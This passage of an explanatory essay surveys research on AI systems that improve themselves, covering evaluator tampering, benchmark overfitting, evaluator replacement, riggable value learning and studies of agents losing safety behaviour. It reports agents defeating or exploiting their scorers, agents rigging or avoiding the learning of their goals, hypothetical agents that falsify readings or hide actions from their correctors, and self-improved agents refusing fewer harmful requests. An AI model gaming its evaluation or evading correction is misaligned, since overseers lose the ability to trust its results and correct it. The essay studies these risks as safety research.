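Experiments with agents that edit their own code therefore rely mostly on preventing the agent from changing its evaluator. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. A coding agent edits its own code, and a programming benchmark scores the result. The system stores every version that still works and can still edit code, even if it scores low, because a weak version may lead to a strong one later. When choosing parents for the next round, it favours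 versions with high scores and few existing offspring. The agent cannot change the archive or the rule for choosing parents, and the language models inside it stay the same.

Over 80 rounds, the system's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks for existing software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages. Versions without self-improvement or without the archive did worse. But Zhang and colleagues also describe a variant that raised its score by defeating the measurement instead of getting better at the task. One case is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that a fixed scoring rule is not enough if the agent can change the evidence it scores.

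### Luck on a reused benchmark

Even if a score leaves nothing out and the agent cannot interfere with it, picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates progress. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate the effect for a loop in which no proposal is any better than the original. The system scores the original and N proposals, and accepts a proposal whenever it beats the current version's score. The ith version to receive a score has a 1/i chance of having the highest so far, so the expected number of acceptances is

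1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1),

which is about 4.2 for 99 proposals.

If the random errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the highest of 100 scores is on average 2.51σ above the true score. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and every version of the system has an even chance of passing each one. Then σ is 5 points, and the highest-scoring of 100 versions will appear to have gained about 12.5 points even though the system has not improved. On new tasks, its average gain would be zero.

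Real self-improvement loops probably overfit less than worst-case theory predicts, because successive versions share most of their code and make many of the same errors on the same tasks. Studies of two heavily reused sources of test data, the image collection ImageNet and the competition site Kaggle, also found less overfitting than the theory predicts.

In this calculation luck only inflates the record, but it can also lower true performance by causing the system to accept harmful changes. If a proposal is 2 points worse than the current version, and each is scored once with the same 5-point error, the proposal scores higher about 39% of the time. A lucky score can also block later progress, because a real improvement may fail to beat it.

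In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (September 2026) proposed an acceptance rule for systems that have to reuse one set of test tasks. The rule is meant to prevent false promotions, which are accepted changes that bring no real gain. Choosing the best of several proposals favours lucky ones, and testing over many rounds creates more opportunities for lucky results. Standard statistical corrections deal with both problems, but they assume that the proposals do not depend on the test data. That assumption fails in a self-improvement loop, because each proposal builds on earlier results from the same tasks and can come to fit their peculiarities.

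Their rule, REUSE, compares the new version with the current one on the same tasks, using only the tasks that one passes and the other fails. If there are M such tasks and the new version passes w of them, REUSE calculates the probability of at least w heads in M tosses of a fair coin and accepts the new version if this probability is low enough. The proposer receives only the decision to accept or reject, as in the sealed audit that Guo and colleagues tested on Breakout.

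Even bare verdicts carry some information about the test tasks, so REUSE allows for every sequence of verdicts that could have occurred. With one proposal per round, the permitted chance of error in round t, after p acceptances, is

α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p)].

Here α is the permitted chance of any error in the whole run, and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways p acceptances could have fallen among the earlier rounds. REUSE uses part of each allowance for the coin-toss test and the rest for estimating the size of the gain.

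Suppose α is 0.05 and the test gets half of each allowance. The threshold in the first round is 0.00625, so if the two versions differ on 20 tasks, the new one has to win at least 16. In round 10, after two acceptances, the threshold is about 0.0000005, and winning all 20 would not be enough. The system can therefore accept later changes only if they bring larger improvements or the test set is bigger. In return, there is at least a 95% chance that every change accepted during the run is a real improvement on tasks of the same kind.

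Sun and colleagues tried several acceptance rules on a loop in which a small language model revised a program that predicts the type of forest on a piece of land. Each run lasted 200 rounds, with up to eight proposals per round. The table covers 30 runs per rule, with 2,000 test examples in each run. The true gain, in percentage points, is measured on 50,000 examples that no rule used.

| Acceptance rule | True gain | Accepted changes per run | False promotions in 30 runs |
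|---|---|---|---|
| Best score in the round | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 |
| Archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's | 3.89 | 6.4 | 34 |
| Separate statistical test for each change | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 |
| Error allowance split evenly over the run | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 |

Under the worst rule tested, 20.7% of the accepted changes were false promotions. But always taking the best score produced as much true gain as REUSE, so the false promotions did little lasting harm in this experiment. REUSE's advantage over that rule was that each step in its record was probably a real improvement. With 10,000 test examples, the evenly split allowance also made no false promotions and gained 6.90 points, compared with 7.19 for REUSE, so a larger test set can replace much of the statistical refinement.

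The guarantee assumes that the test tasks are a random sample that played no part in development, which may not be true of a public benchmark. It also concerns only the score. Every step from p₀ to p₃ really improves the timed score, so with enough tasks REUSE would accept the whole series.

### The evidence behind published claims

Chen and colleagues also examined how researchers support their claims of recursive self-improvement. They audited 114 studies, 90 of which describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. The table shows how many of the 90 reported each kind of evidence.

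| Evidence | Studies |
|---|---|
| Some evaluation beyond the tasks used in development | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| Evaluation on tasks that played no part in selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| A comparison method with an equal budget | 33 of 90 (37%) |
| Outside evaluation of at least two complete runs | 20 of 90 (22%) |

The gap between the first two rows matters most for benchmark reuse because it includes 14 studies that also used their evaluation tasks for selection, for example to choose which version to report. The last row matters because a loop may succeed once by luck.

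Evidence that a system has become better at improving itself is rarer still. Of the 90 studies, 26 claim that the improver, the part of the system that proposes changes, got better. Twenty-three of them report some related comparison, but only four run an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with the same budget.

Without this comparison, rising scores are ambiguous. Suppose any improver adds 0.1 points to system A and 0.8 points to system B. If an early improver works on A and a later one works on B, the later one will look eight times as good, even though they are equally effective. One of the four adequate studies, MetaRSI, avoided this problem by making two copies of a system. The original improver added 4.9 points to one copy, and the updated improver added 7.2 points to the other.

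The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that a system that scores better at programming will also be better at improving itself, since editing its own code is also programming. Its successor lets the system edit the procedure that proposes changes, but the evaluation method stays fixed. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) doubt that the assumption holds outside programming, because an agent that gets better at poetry need not get better at editing code. They report improvers that remain useful on new kinds of task, but state that this does not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

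The audit's figures are somewhat uncertain. An AI assistant first coded the studies, and an independent person then coded a random sample. Where the two disagreed, a third reader sided with the person in 174 of 177 cases. Among the sampled studies that claim recursive self-improvement, only 45% used tasks that played no part in selection, and 14% evaluated at least two complete runs, so the figures in the table may be too favorable. However, a missing comparison does not show that a claim is false, and the audit did not test the systems.

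### Errors that an outsider can find

An external standard can still be useful when the scoring goes wrong, as one run of the Infinity Machine shows. An agent chose the problem and wrote the scorer, with no person involved after launch. The task was to design a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons, that sorts 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible. The agent reversed the scale by mistake, so a network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, while the best known network, with 180, scored 0.455. A network with 179 comparisons would have set a record but scored 0.364.

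Automatic validation, a second agent's audit and a third agent's independent check all missed the mistake. It did not affect the outcome, because no agent found a working network with 179 comparisons. If one had, the system would have treated the network as a regression and left it out of the final report. Anyone can count a network's comparisons and check whether it sorts every input without relying on the scorer, so Ganesan could discover that the ranking was reversed.

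The same is true of the other failures. A longer time limit reveals the successes that p₃ has lost, comparing a false chessboard with the real one reveals the mismatch, and testing on new tasks shows that a high score was luck. An external standard does not prevent drift, but it lets someone outside the loop detect the error. When a system's only standard is its own opinion, an outsider who doubts a verdict must first find something independent to compare it with.

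Even when a system's standard is external and fixed, someone still has to check how the system is meeting it. Ganesan reports four incidents in which the Infinity Machine's agents exploited a lenient scorer. In two of them, the agents had described the loophole in their written reports before he noticed it in the scores.

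## Can the standard be improved without losing its anchor?

A fixed external standard stops being useful once every candidate passes it, a problem researchers call benchmark saturation. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) ran a search for programs that write scientific papers, with an unchanging language model as the reviewer. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's test papers, so its verdicts could no longer separate a good writer from a better one.

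Letting the standard change freely creates a different problem. Pu and colleagues warn that when a system also revises its evaluation criteria, its score may rise because the criteria now measure something different, as in the earlier example of the retrained judge.

Iacob and colleagues designed the Red Queen Gödel Machine to avoid both problems. Its evaluators can change during a run, but changes are accepted mainly when they improve performance on a fixed set of labelled examples, so the standard is both rewritable and grounded. The name comes from the biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis, which holds that species have to keep adapting because their competitors do.

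### How the system replaces an evaluator

Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system keeps an archive of versions that edit their own code. In the paper-writing task, each version contains a writer, a reviewer and a meta-agent, which edits all three. The meta-agent cannot edit the program that runs the search and records the scores. The system divides its run into periods called epochs and repeats four steps:

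1. It freezes one reviewer, which grades every writer until the epoch ends.
2. Meanwhile, the meta-agent creates new versions, which include new reviewers. The system tests these challengers on the anchor, a set of 100 papers with known decisions, half of them acceptances.
3. At the end of the epoch, the system compares the current reviewer with the challengers by a cautious estimate of their accuracy on the anchor. The highest estimate wins, and a tie keeps the current reviewer.
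4. If a challenger wins, the system erases every score that depended on the old reviewer. It rescores an old version only when the search returns to it.

The cautious estimate is the figure that a reviewer's true accuracy exceeds with 95% probability, given its record and a prior that treats every accuracy as equally likely. A reviewer that is right on 5 papers out of 5 gets only 61%, while one that is right on 90 out of 100 gets 84%, so a short lucky streak is not enough to win. The meta-agent sees results from a separate training set but never from the anchor, a precaution similar to the sealed audit of the Breakout programs.

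Erasing the old scores matters because reviewers differ in strictness. Suppose the old reviewer accepted 45 of writer A's 50 papers. A stricter new reviewer accepts 30 of writer B's 50 papers and would accept only 20 of A's. If the old scores stayed, A would lead by 45 to 30, but B leads by 30 to 20 once the new reviewer rescores A's papers. When Iacob and colleagues switched erasure off, a new reviewer hardly changed the ranking of the versions.

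Each epoch uses a different reviewer, so a rise in a writer's score from one epoch to the next is not evidence of progress. Iacob and colleagues picked the best writer within each epoch, then used separate judges to compare the winners.

The system can replace its reviewer only after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. With this spacing, a run of 12,288 evaluations needs at most twice that many rescorings. If the system could replace its reviewer after every evaluation and rescored everything each time, the total could reach about 75 million.

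### Can small losses add up?

A replacement may be worse than the evaluator it displaces, because the system only estimates how good each one is. Let Q(e) be evaluator e's exact score on the whole anchor, and suppose every estimate is within η of it. The candidate with the highest estimate wins, so

Q(new) ≥ Q(best candidate) − 2η ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

The error counts twice because the system may underrate the old evaluator by η and overrate the new one by η. If η is 5 points, a single replacement can make the evaluator up to 10 points worse.

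The bound applies to one replacement at a time. Suppose the system draws fresh estimates at every checkpoint, and each incumbent has only one new challenger.

| Checkpoint | Incumbent's exact score | Its estimate | Challenger's exact score | Its estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 75 | 71 | 76 |
| 2 | 71 | 66 | 62 | 67 |
| 3 | 62 | 57 | 53 | 58 |

The challenger wins each time, and three replacements lower the exact score from 80 to 53. The losses add up, as the effects of Gandhi's pills did.

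Keeping the old estimates prevents this. The winner of the first contest would keep its estimate of 76, so the next winner would need an estimate above 76 and therefore an exact score above 71. In general, every later winner has a higher estimate than the original evaluator, so its exact score can never fall more than 2η below the original's, however many replacements there are.

Keeping displaced evaluators as candidates also works, even with fresh estimates. The original evaluator, which scored 80, would still be a candidate at checkpoint 3, so the bound would require the winner to score at least 70.

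The Red Queen Gödel Machine combines elements of both. Results on the anchor survive erasure because they do not depend on the displaced evaluator, and later tests add to them. In one programming run, the system made 11 replacements but used only eight different reviewers, so some displaced reviewers must have returned. The system should therefore lose no more than about 2η on the anchor relative to the best candidate, provided its estimates are accurate to within η. If it tested every candidate on the whole anchor, η would be zero and each replacement would be a real gain on those examples.

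Even an exact score measures an evaluator only on those examples. Reusing the same examples for many decisions favours evaluators that happen to do well on them, as with any reused benchmark. The evaluator may also behave differently on the work that the search produces.

### What the experiments found

Iacob and colleagues compared their system with HGM-H, a similar search whose evaluators stay fixed. They ran each method once per task. The table shows the best result from each run.

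| Task | Fixed evaluators | Changing evaluators | Who or what gave the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, long programming tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% | Hidden tests |
| Polyglot, shorter programming tasks | 69.9% | 71.7% | Hidden tests |
| Scientific papers accepted | 21.8% | 40.5% | Four model judges |
| Olympiad proofs, mean score out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 | Three model graders |

On DeepSWE, the new system solved 23 of 28 tasks, compared with 21, a difference that could easily be luck. On Polyglot, the difference was three tasks out of 166, although the new system used fewer tokens.

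The changing reviewer's verdicts are also unlikely to have produced the DeepSWE gain. The benchmark's own tests already scored the coder, and the reviewer only added a second verdict. The system had replaced the reviewer three times before it found the winning coder. Those three reviewers accepted 40 of the 41 failing patches they judged during the run, so their verdicts carried almost no information. The reviewer role may have helped in another way, since most accepted edits changed code that the coder and reviewer shared.

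The same run shows that success on an anchor may not carry over to new work. A later reviewer scored 0.36 on the labelled patches, up from 0.22 for the reviewers before it, but it accepted 92% of both the failing and the passing patches from the search. Only the final reviewer, which scored 0.48, clearly distinguished the two. It accepted 21% of failing patches and 35% of passing ones, so it also rejected most of the patches that passed.

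Paper writing had the largest gain. Using about as many search tokens as HGM-H, the new system found a writer with an acceptance rate of 38.8%. Its best writer reached 40.5% but took about five times as many tokens. All four judges preferred that best writer to HGM-H's. One of the judges came from the new system, but excluding it leaves acceptance rates of 43.7% for the best writer and 25.7% for HGM-H's.

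No human expert read these papers. The four judges had different instructions and code, but all ran on GPT-5.5, which also wrote the papers. They accepted from 5% to 86% of the best writer's papers, so the average acceptance rate depends heavily on which judges are used. Zhou's experiment with school mathematics showed that even judges from different model families can come to accept more wrong answers together. The higher acceptance rate may reflect better papers or a closer match to what GPT-5.5 tends to accept.

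The results on proofs were mixed. The best prover's mean of 4.33 was slightly above the 4.07 of IMO25, a hand-designed procedure, but IMO25 received full marks in more gradings (55.0% versus 48.3%). Without the grader the new system had produced, the means were 4.03 for the best prover and 4.08 for IMO25. Each mean has a standard error of about 0.4, so any of these differences could be due to chance. A cheaper prover from the same run only matched HGM-H.

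A standard can also become harder without a model judge. In another experiment, agents wrote reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and the system gradually put larger obstacles in the robot's path. Iacob and colleagues then asked the agents for reward functions that would make the robot jump, a task that had not been part of the search. All five runs with obstacles produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five without them. The simulator measured the result in both cases, so the verdict still came from outside the agents as the tasks changed.

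None of the experiments removed the anchor and let a learned evaluator change without it. The appendices report runs without replacement, without erasure and without an adversarial objective, but the reviewers and graders were still scored against labelled data. In one of these comparisons, the reviewer's accuracy on the anchor was 78% without replacement and 91% with it. This suggests that replacement can improve an anchored evaluator, which is unsurprising because the system selects for that score. The experiments don't test whether the anchor prevents drift, so the case for it rests on the selection bound and on evidence from other systems.

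### When the labels are too narrow

Selecting evaluators on labelled data rewards only the distinctions the labels make. A reviewer chosen for its accuracy on human-written papers gets no credit for spotting a fault that occurs only in machine-written ones. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A good anchor keeps an evaluator accurate but confines it to what the labelled data can measure, and a weak or biased anchor lets it drift.

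Wrong labels can do more direct harm. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes automated systems that rewrote their own prompts for commercial work such as legal compliance review. In one case, the optimizer deleted correct compliance rules because doing so made the output match a corrupted label.

Iacob and colleagues tried to go beyond their labels by adding an adversarial objective. HGM-H's reviewer had accepted the machine-written papers from three writers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate for human-written ones. So whenever the new system replaced a reviewer, it collected the machine-written papers that the old one had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The selection score became

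½ × share of good papers accepted + ¼ × share of bad papers rejected + ¼ × share of collected papers rejected.

A reviewer that rejects everything scores 0 + ¼ + ¼ = ½. One that accepts everything also scores ½, so neither shortcut pays.

The resulting reviewer accepted 29% and 31% of the papers by the system's two main writers, and 32% of the human-written papers. Iacob and colleagues conclude that it was equally strict with the system's papers and the human ones, but that follows only if the two groups were equally good, which nobody established.

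The reviewer also became stricter with human-written papers. The test set contained 50 that had been accepted and 50 that had been rejected. Its 80% accuracy and 32% acceptance rate imply that it rejected 19 of the 50 accepted papers, compared with 12 for the reviewer it replaced, but accepted only one of the 50 rejected papers, compared with four.

The adversarial objective also weakens the anchor. It contributes up to 25 of the 100 points, so even with exact scores, the winner can score up to 25 points lower on the labelled part than the best candidate on that part. The collected papers change with each replacement, so an evaluator can win under one collection and lose under the next even if its accuracy on the labels stays the same.

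The system also now supplies part of its own standard. The DeepSWE run applied the same method to patches, and most of the patches its early reviewers accepted had passed the tests. If the collection included those patches, the objective rewarded later reviewers for rejecting correct work, which might help explain why the final reviewer rejected 65% of passing patches.

Iacob and colleagues think researchers should add richer objectives and use the anchor as a guardrail instead of the main target. But they hold that ground truth must remain part of the selection rule to stop the system from diverging.

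### Learning a goal from evidence

Theorists met the same problem when they asked how an agent could learn its goal. The realistic agent described earlier resists changes to its utility function, even corrections. Value learning instead gives the agent a fixed rule for drawing conclusions about its goal and lets those conclusions change. According to LessWrong's *Value learning*, Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that an agent should consider many possible utility functions, give each a probability based on its history, and maximize the average:

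value of an action = Σ P(h | action) × Σ P(U | h) × U(h).

The first sum runs over possible histories, h, and the second over possible utility functions, U. Suppose a chess agent thinks there is a 70% chance that its designers want it to win and a 30% chance that they want a tutor who lets beginners win. It has a 70% chance of doing what they want if it plays to win, and a 100% chance if it can ask them first, so it has a reason to seek the correction that the realistic agent would block.

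*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves that, under broad conditions, an agent gains expected utility by pausing to refine its values before it acts.

The rule P(U | h) matters a lot because the agent's own actions are part of h. An agent that learns its goal from people might influence those people, for example by drugging them to make its job easier (*Embedded Agency*, 2019). *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) had already studied when an agent has an incentive to steer its learning towards convenient values.

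### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two ways an agent can affect what it learns. The paper describes a learning process as a rule that gives each possible reward function a probability once the history is complete.

- A process is riggable if the agent's choice of actions can change the average reward function it expects to learn.
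- A process is influenceable unless facts about the environment alone fix the probability of each reward function, so that the agent's actions can only reveal those facts.

Every riggable process is influenceable, but an agent can influence some processes without being able to rig them.

Their example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor and decides which by asking either the mother or the father. Being a banker is easier, so a child who learns that banking is the right goal gets a reward of 10, while one who learns that medicine is right gets 1. Whether the child can manipulate the result depends on what the parents would say.

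| What the parents would say | Expected reward from asking the mother | Expected reward from asking the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, with equal chances of "banker" and "doctor" | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each has an equal chance of saying either, independently | 5.5 | 5.5 | Influenceable but not riggable |
| The mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

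If the parents agree, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled. If their answers are independent, they disagree half the time, and the child's choice of parent then decides the career. The child cannot tell in advance which career each parent will name, so neither choice has an advantage on average. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", choosing which parent to ask is just a way of choosing a goal.

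Rigging can make an agent accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career is right. In the riggable case, the child still asks her, because doing so gives 10 − 1 = 9 points, while asking the father gives 1. Yet under either reward function alone, asking the father is better.

An agent can manipulate a process even when it cannot rig it. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goal so that it is rewarded if its side loses. "White should win" and "black should win" are each still 50% likely to be the goal, so the process is unriggable. But if the agent wins 60% of games when it tries to win and loses 95% when it tries to lose, reversing the goal raises its expected reward from 0.6 to 0.95.

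An agent may also avoid learning its goal. Armstrong and colleagues built a small grid in which an agent could visit its parents, collect money worth 10 to a banker, or collect a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor. Each move reduced its reward by 0.1, and the agent gave the two goals equal weight until it asked a parent. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent went straight to the money without asking. It expected a reward of ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, but its reward under the doctor goal was −0.1. A system that avoids an audit because it expects to fail would have the same incentive. London and Mohseni's result therefore cannot extend to every way of learning a goal.

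An uninfluenceable process is a formal version of a grounded standard, because its verdict depends on facts that the agent can investigate but cannot influence. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the labelled papers provide such a standard because their labels existed before the run. The writers and reviewers determine what goes into the collection of machine-written papers, so that collection is not a grounded standard.

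A goal can be wrong even if no action can influence it. If a child's career depended on whether it rained on the day the child was born, no action could change the weather that day, but it would be a poor guide to the right career.

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by using a counterfactual. Suppose an agent must maximize whatever reward is described in a message that someone will put in an envelope an hour from now. The agent could write the message itself. But if the instruction refers instead to what the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing a message, because that message isn't evidence of what the envelope would have contained.

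In the grid, the counterfactual goal was whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her. When the parents' answers were independent, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer, and expected a reward of 5.2. Judged by the mother's answer, it averaged 2.45, while the counterfactual agent averaged 5.0. This comparison depends on the designers' choice to treat the mother's answer as correct. The agent also has to work out what would have happened, which is much harder outside a grid of 12 squares.

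Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs, since an agent that can influence those people can influence what they change. Designers who want to rule out rigging therefore have to decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. The Red Queen Gödel Machine faces the same trade-off, since it cannot rig labels that people fixed before the run, but those labels won't reflect anything people learn later.

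## Can human values serve as an anchor?

An anchor can correct a system only about what the anchor measures. The rules of chess determine who won a game, and a thermometer can show that a weather forecast was wrong. Neither determines whether a chess program should let a beginner win or how much a city should spend on flood defences. A system could therefore have an outside check on all its beliefs and abilities but none on its goals.

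Suppose a medical AI learns that a drug prevents strokes but leaves some patients too tired to work. Trials can correct its mistakes about either effect. Whether the drug is worth taking also depends on how much patients mind each outcome, which no trial of the drug measures. The system can ask the patients, since their preferences are also facts about the world. Human values could therefore serve as an anchor, but someone has to decide which facts about people count, and the system may be able to change those facts.

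### Rewards that come from the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. They object to "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates an agent's proposal before its results are known. An agent trained this way gets no credit for a strategy the expert underrates, so the expert's understanding limits how good the agent can become. The agent also inherits the expert's mistakes. If it had been trained on the judgments of experts 5,000 years ago, it might have explained physical events as the work of spirits, and only experiments could have corrected it.

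David Silver and Richard Sutton's "Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes "grounded rewards", signals from the environment such as exam results for a language tutor or measurements of strength for an agent designing materials. Its example of what such signals can achieve is AlphaProof, a mathematics program from Google DeepMind. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

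People can also supply grounded rewards when they judge a result rather than a proposal. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it tasted good, whereas an expert reading the recipe can only predict whether it will.

The environment offers countless signals, however, and an agent needs some way to choose which to pursue. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a reward function that adapts to the user. A neural network would take the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input, and output a single number as the reward. If the user asked to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The agent would learn to maximize this reward, while a slower process used the user's reports of how satisfied they were to adjust how the network combined the signals. This way, a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of independent learning.

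In this proposal, the agent gains competence from the environment but gets its goals from the user, so the proposal does not assume that the world supplies values. The standard can change while remaining anchored to humans. Designers do not have to foresee every mistake, as long as someone notices it in time. A call centre that pays staff by the number of calls they finish may find them hanging up on customers, and can then change the bonus. Silver and Sutton expect that people could likewise correct an agent told to make paperclips long before it used up the Earth's resources. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee perfect alignment, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

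### Why feedback may not be enough

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, thinks this leaves the main problem unsolved. In *Foom & Doom 2* he points out that programmers write reward functions in code, not in natural language. A user who asks to get fitter has in mind many conditions that heart rate, sleep and steps do not capture. An agent that is good at raising those numbers may do it in a way the user would hate.

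The invented scores below show what feedback can and cannot correct in the fitness example.

| Agent's plan | Tracker readings | User's reported satisfaction | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give sound advice | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Pester the user into walking all night | 90 | 10 | −40 |
| Falsify the readings and congratulate the user | 95 | 90 | 0 |

An agent that can only advise or pester its user will pester at first, because pestering produces better readings on the tracker. When the user complains, the reward function changes and the agent switches to sound advice. Silver and Sutton describe this process, and it works. But if the agent later becomes able to falsify the readings, falsifying them scores highest on both the tracker and the user's satisfaction, so the user's feedback no longer corrects the agent's behavior.

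Byrnes objects that a better way of choosing among reward functions does not help if a capable agent would do something dangerous under every one of them. Making the user's feedback the final goal does not help either, because the agent could then gain by pressuring or deceiving the user. An agent that expects to be corrected can also plan for this, for example by hiding what it does. Byrnes accepts that finding and fixing faults works for present systems and will keep working for some time, but its success so far is weak evidence about agents that can anticipate the fixes.

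A second problem arises even if the reward function is right. An agent usually plans with a learned estimate of what will be rewarded, and this estimate may be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The reward can correct the estimate after the agent carries out a bad plan, but that is too late if the agent has already copied itself onto computers that nobody else controls.

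The objection applies mainly to agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning, as Silver and Sutton expect future agents to. Today's language models get much of their behaviour from imitating human writing, which includes much ordinary decency. Byrnes also thinks that a solution probably exists, since some very capable people are kind, but that nobody has yet found a reward function that would produce an agent that is both capable and kind.

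He has not proved that every available reward function is dangerous. But the case for gradual correction assumes that people can see an agent's mistakes and undo them, and Silver and Sutton describe no mechanism for keeping this true as agents improve. Their safety argument is plausible for an AI fitness coach whose user can check the readings, but much weaker for an agent that controls the information its user sees.

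### Which traits survive repeated self-modification?

Suppose someone builds an agent that cares about people, and it designs a successor, which designs another. According to an argument from the online alignment community, the agents' ability to plan will probably survive this process, but their care for people may not.

Planning is useful for almost any goal. If one version of a self-improving system loses some of its ability to plan, it will do badly at most tasks, and it or its successor will have reason to restore the ability. The environment does not enforce care for people in the same way. A version that cares slightly less, or has a slightly different idea of what caring means, may do just as well at designing software, and later versions then start from the changed idea.

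To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose each redesign has a 2% chance of removing a given trait. If nothing restores care once it is gone, the chance that it survives 100 redesigns is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If a version that has lost the ability to plan has a 90% chance of regaining it at the next redesign, the long-run chance that a version can plan is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.02), or about 98%.

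Care could be lost unintentionally in several ways. An agent with many separate motives may consult only some of them when it designs a successor, much as a person writing down a theory of the good life may forget to mention fun. A few strong motives may also crowd out many weak ones. Some values may depend on a particular way of thinking, so that a large increase in intelligence changes them.

The theory of goal preservation suggests the opposite. If the realistic agent described earlier had the goal of caring for people, it would reject any successor that it expected to care less. Care could then persist even if the environment did not sustain it, because the agent would check its successors for it.

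These arguments assume different kinds of agent. The realistic agent has an explicit goal and predicts perfectly how each change will affect it. The agent that loses its care has a collection of motives that it understands poorly, which describes people better, and probably also systems built on language models. Such an agent would be safe from this kind of drift once it could recognise the danger and check its successors reliably, but it might make large changes to itself before then. It might also notice its values changing and conclude that it was making moral progress.

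Whether anything outside an agent sustains its care for people also depends on the circumstances. While people control its electricity, money and deployment, an agent that treats them badly may lose all three. But this pressure rewards behaviour that people can observe, so it sustains the appearance of care at least as well as care itself. It also weakens as people lose control.

### Evidence from agents that improve themselves

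No experiment has followed an agent's care for people through 100 redesigns. Several have tested a more modest claim, that improving an agent at one task can weaken behaviour the task does not reward. They usually measure whether the agent refuses harmful requests.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) tested the models produced by Absolute Zero, the system that sets its own programming tasks and checks the answers with Python. After self-training, all the models gave safe responses to harmful requests less often than before. Safety declined gradually when two models went through the training again for 200 steps, with tests every 10 steps. Python's checks were as reliable at the end as at the beginning, but they had no bearing on which requests a model should refuse. Brief safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below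 its starting level. Some of the starting models had not yet been trained as assistants, so they may have had few deliberate safeguards to lose.

Agents can lose safeguards even when their weights stay the same. The table shows how two other systems responded to requests for harmful code before and after they improved themselves on ordinary programming tasks.

| System | What it changed | Requests refused | Requests carried out |
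|---|---|---|---|
| SE-Agent | Its memory, over three rounds of software repair | 99.4% → 54.4% | 0.6% → 20.6% |
| AFlow | Its workflow, over 20 rounds of programming problems | 36.3% → 5.6% | 54.4% → 83.1% |

The improved AFlow workflow, which looked harmless, wrote three solutions and then combined or chose among them. The choosing step tended to select the more detailed solution, which for a malicious program was often the more harmful one. For SE-Agent, Shao and colleagues added an instruction to treat memories as references and decide independently. This raised the refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, which reversed only about a quarter of the drop in refusals.

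Some experiments in *Your Agent May Misevolve* do not involve self-improvement. In one, the researchers wrote the memories by hand and gave them to seven models. In another, they tested whether agents would notice malicious code hidden in public software, and the best agent rejected only 7.28% of the samples. These experiments reveal weaknesses that could harm a self-improving agent, but they do not show that self-improvement caused those weaknesses.

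*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, gives better evidence about the cause. Agents with frozen weights completed harmless tasks on websites and saved notes on what they had learned. They were then given harmful browser tasks with their notes available. In a control condition, extra instructions of the same length replaced the notes. The table gives the share of harmful tasks the agents carried out.

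| Model | Without notes | With notes | With extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The control rules out longer prompts as the main explanation. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues attribute the change to the content of the notes, which covered how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them. Retrieving more notes at a time made one agent even less safe. When the agents also saved notes on their refusals, they carried out fewer harmful tasks but refused more harmless ones.

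Some of the apparent loss of safety was a gain in competence. When notes turned a safe response into an unsafe one in simulated household tasks, the main cause in 18% to 39% of the cases examined, depending on the model, was that the notes helped the agent write its commands in the correct format. Without the notes, the agent had been safe partly because it was unable to act. In the browser tasks, this was the main cause in at most 17% of cases, so it cannot explain most of the results in the table.

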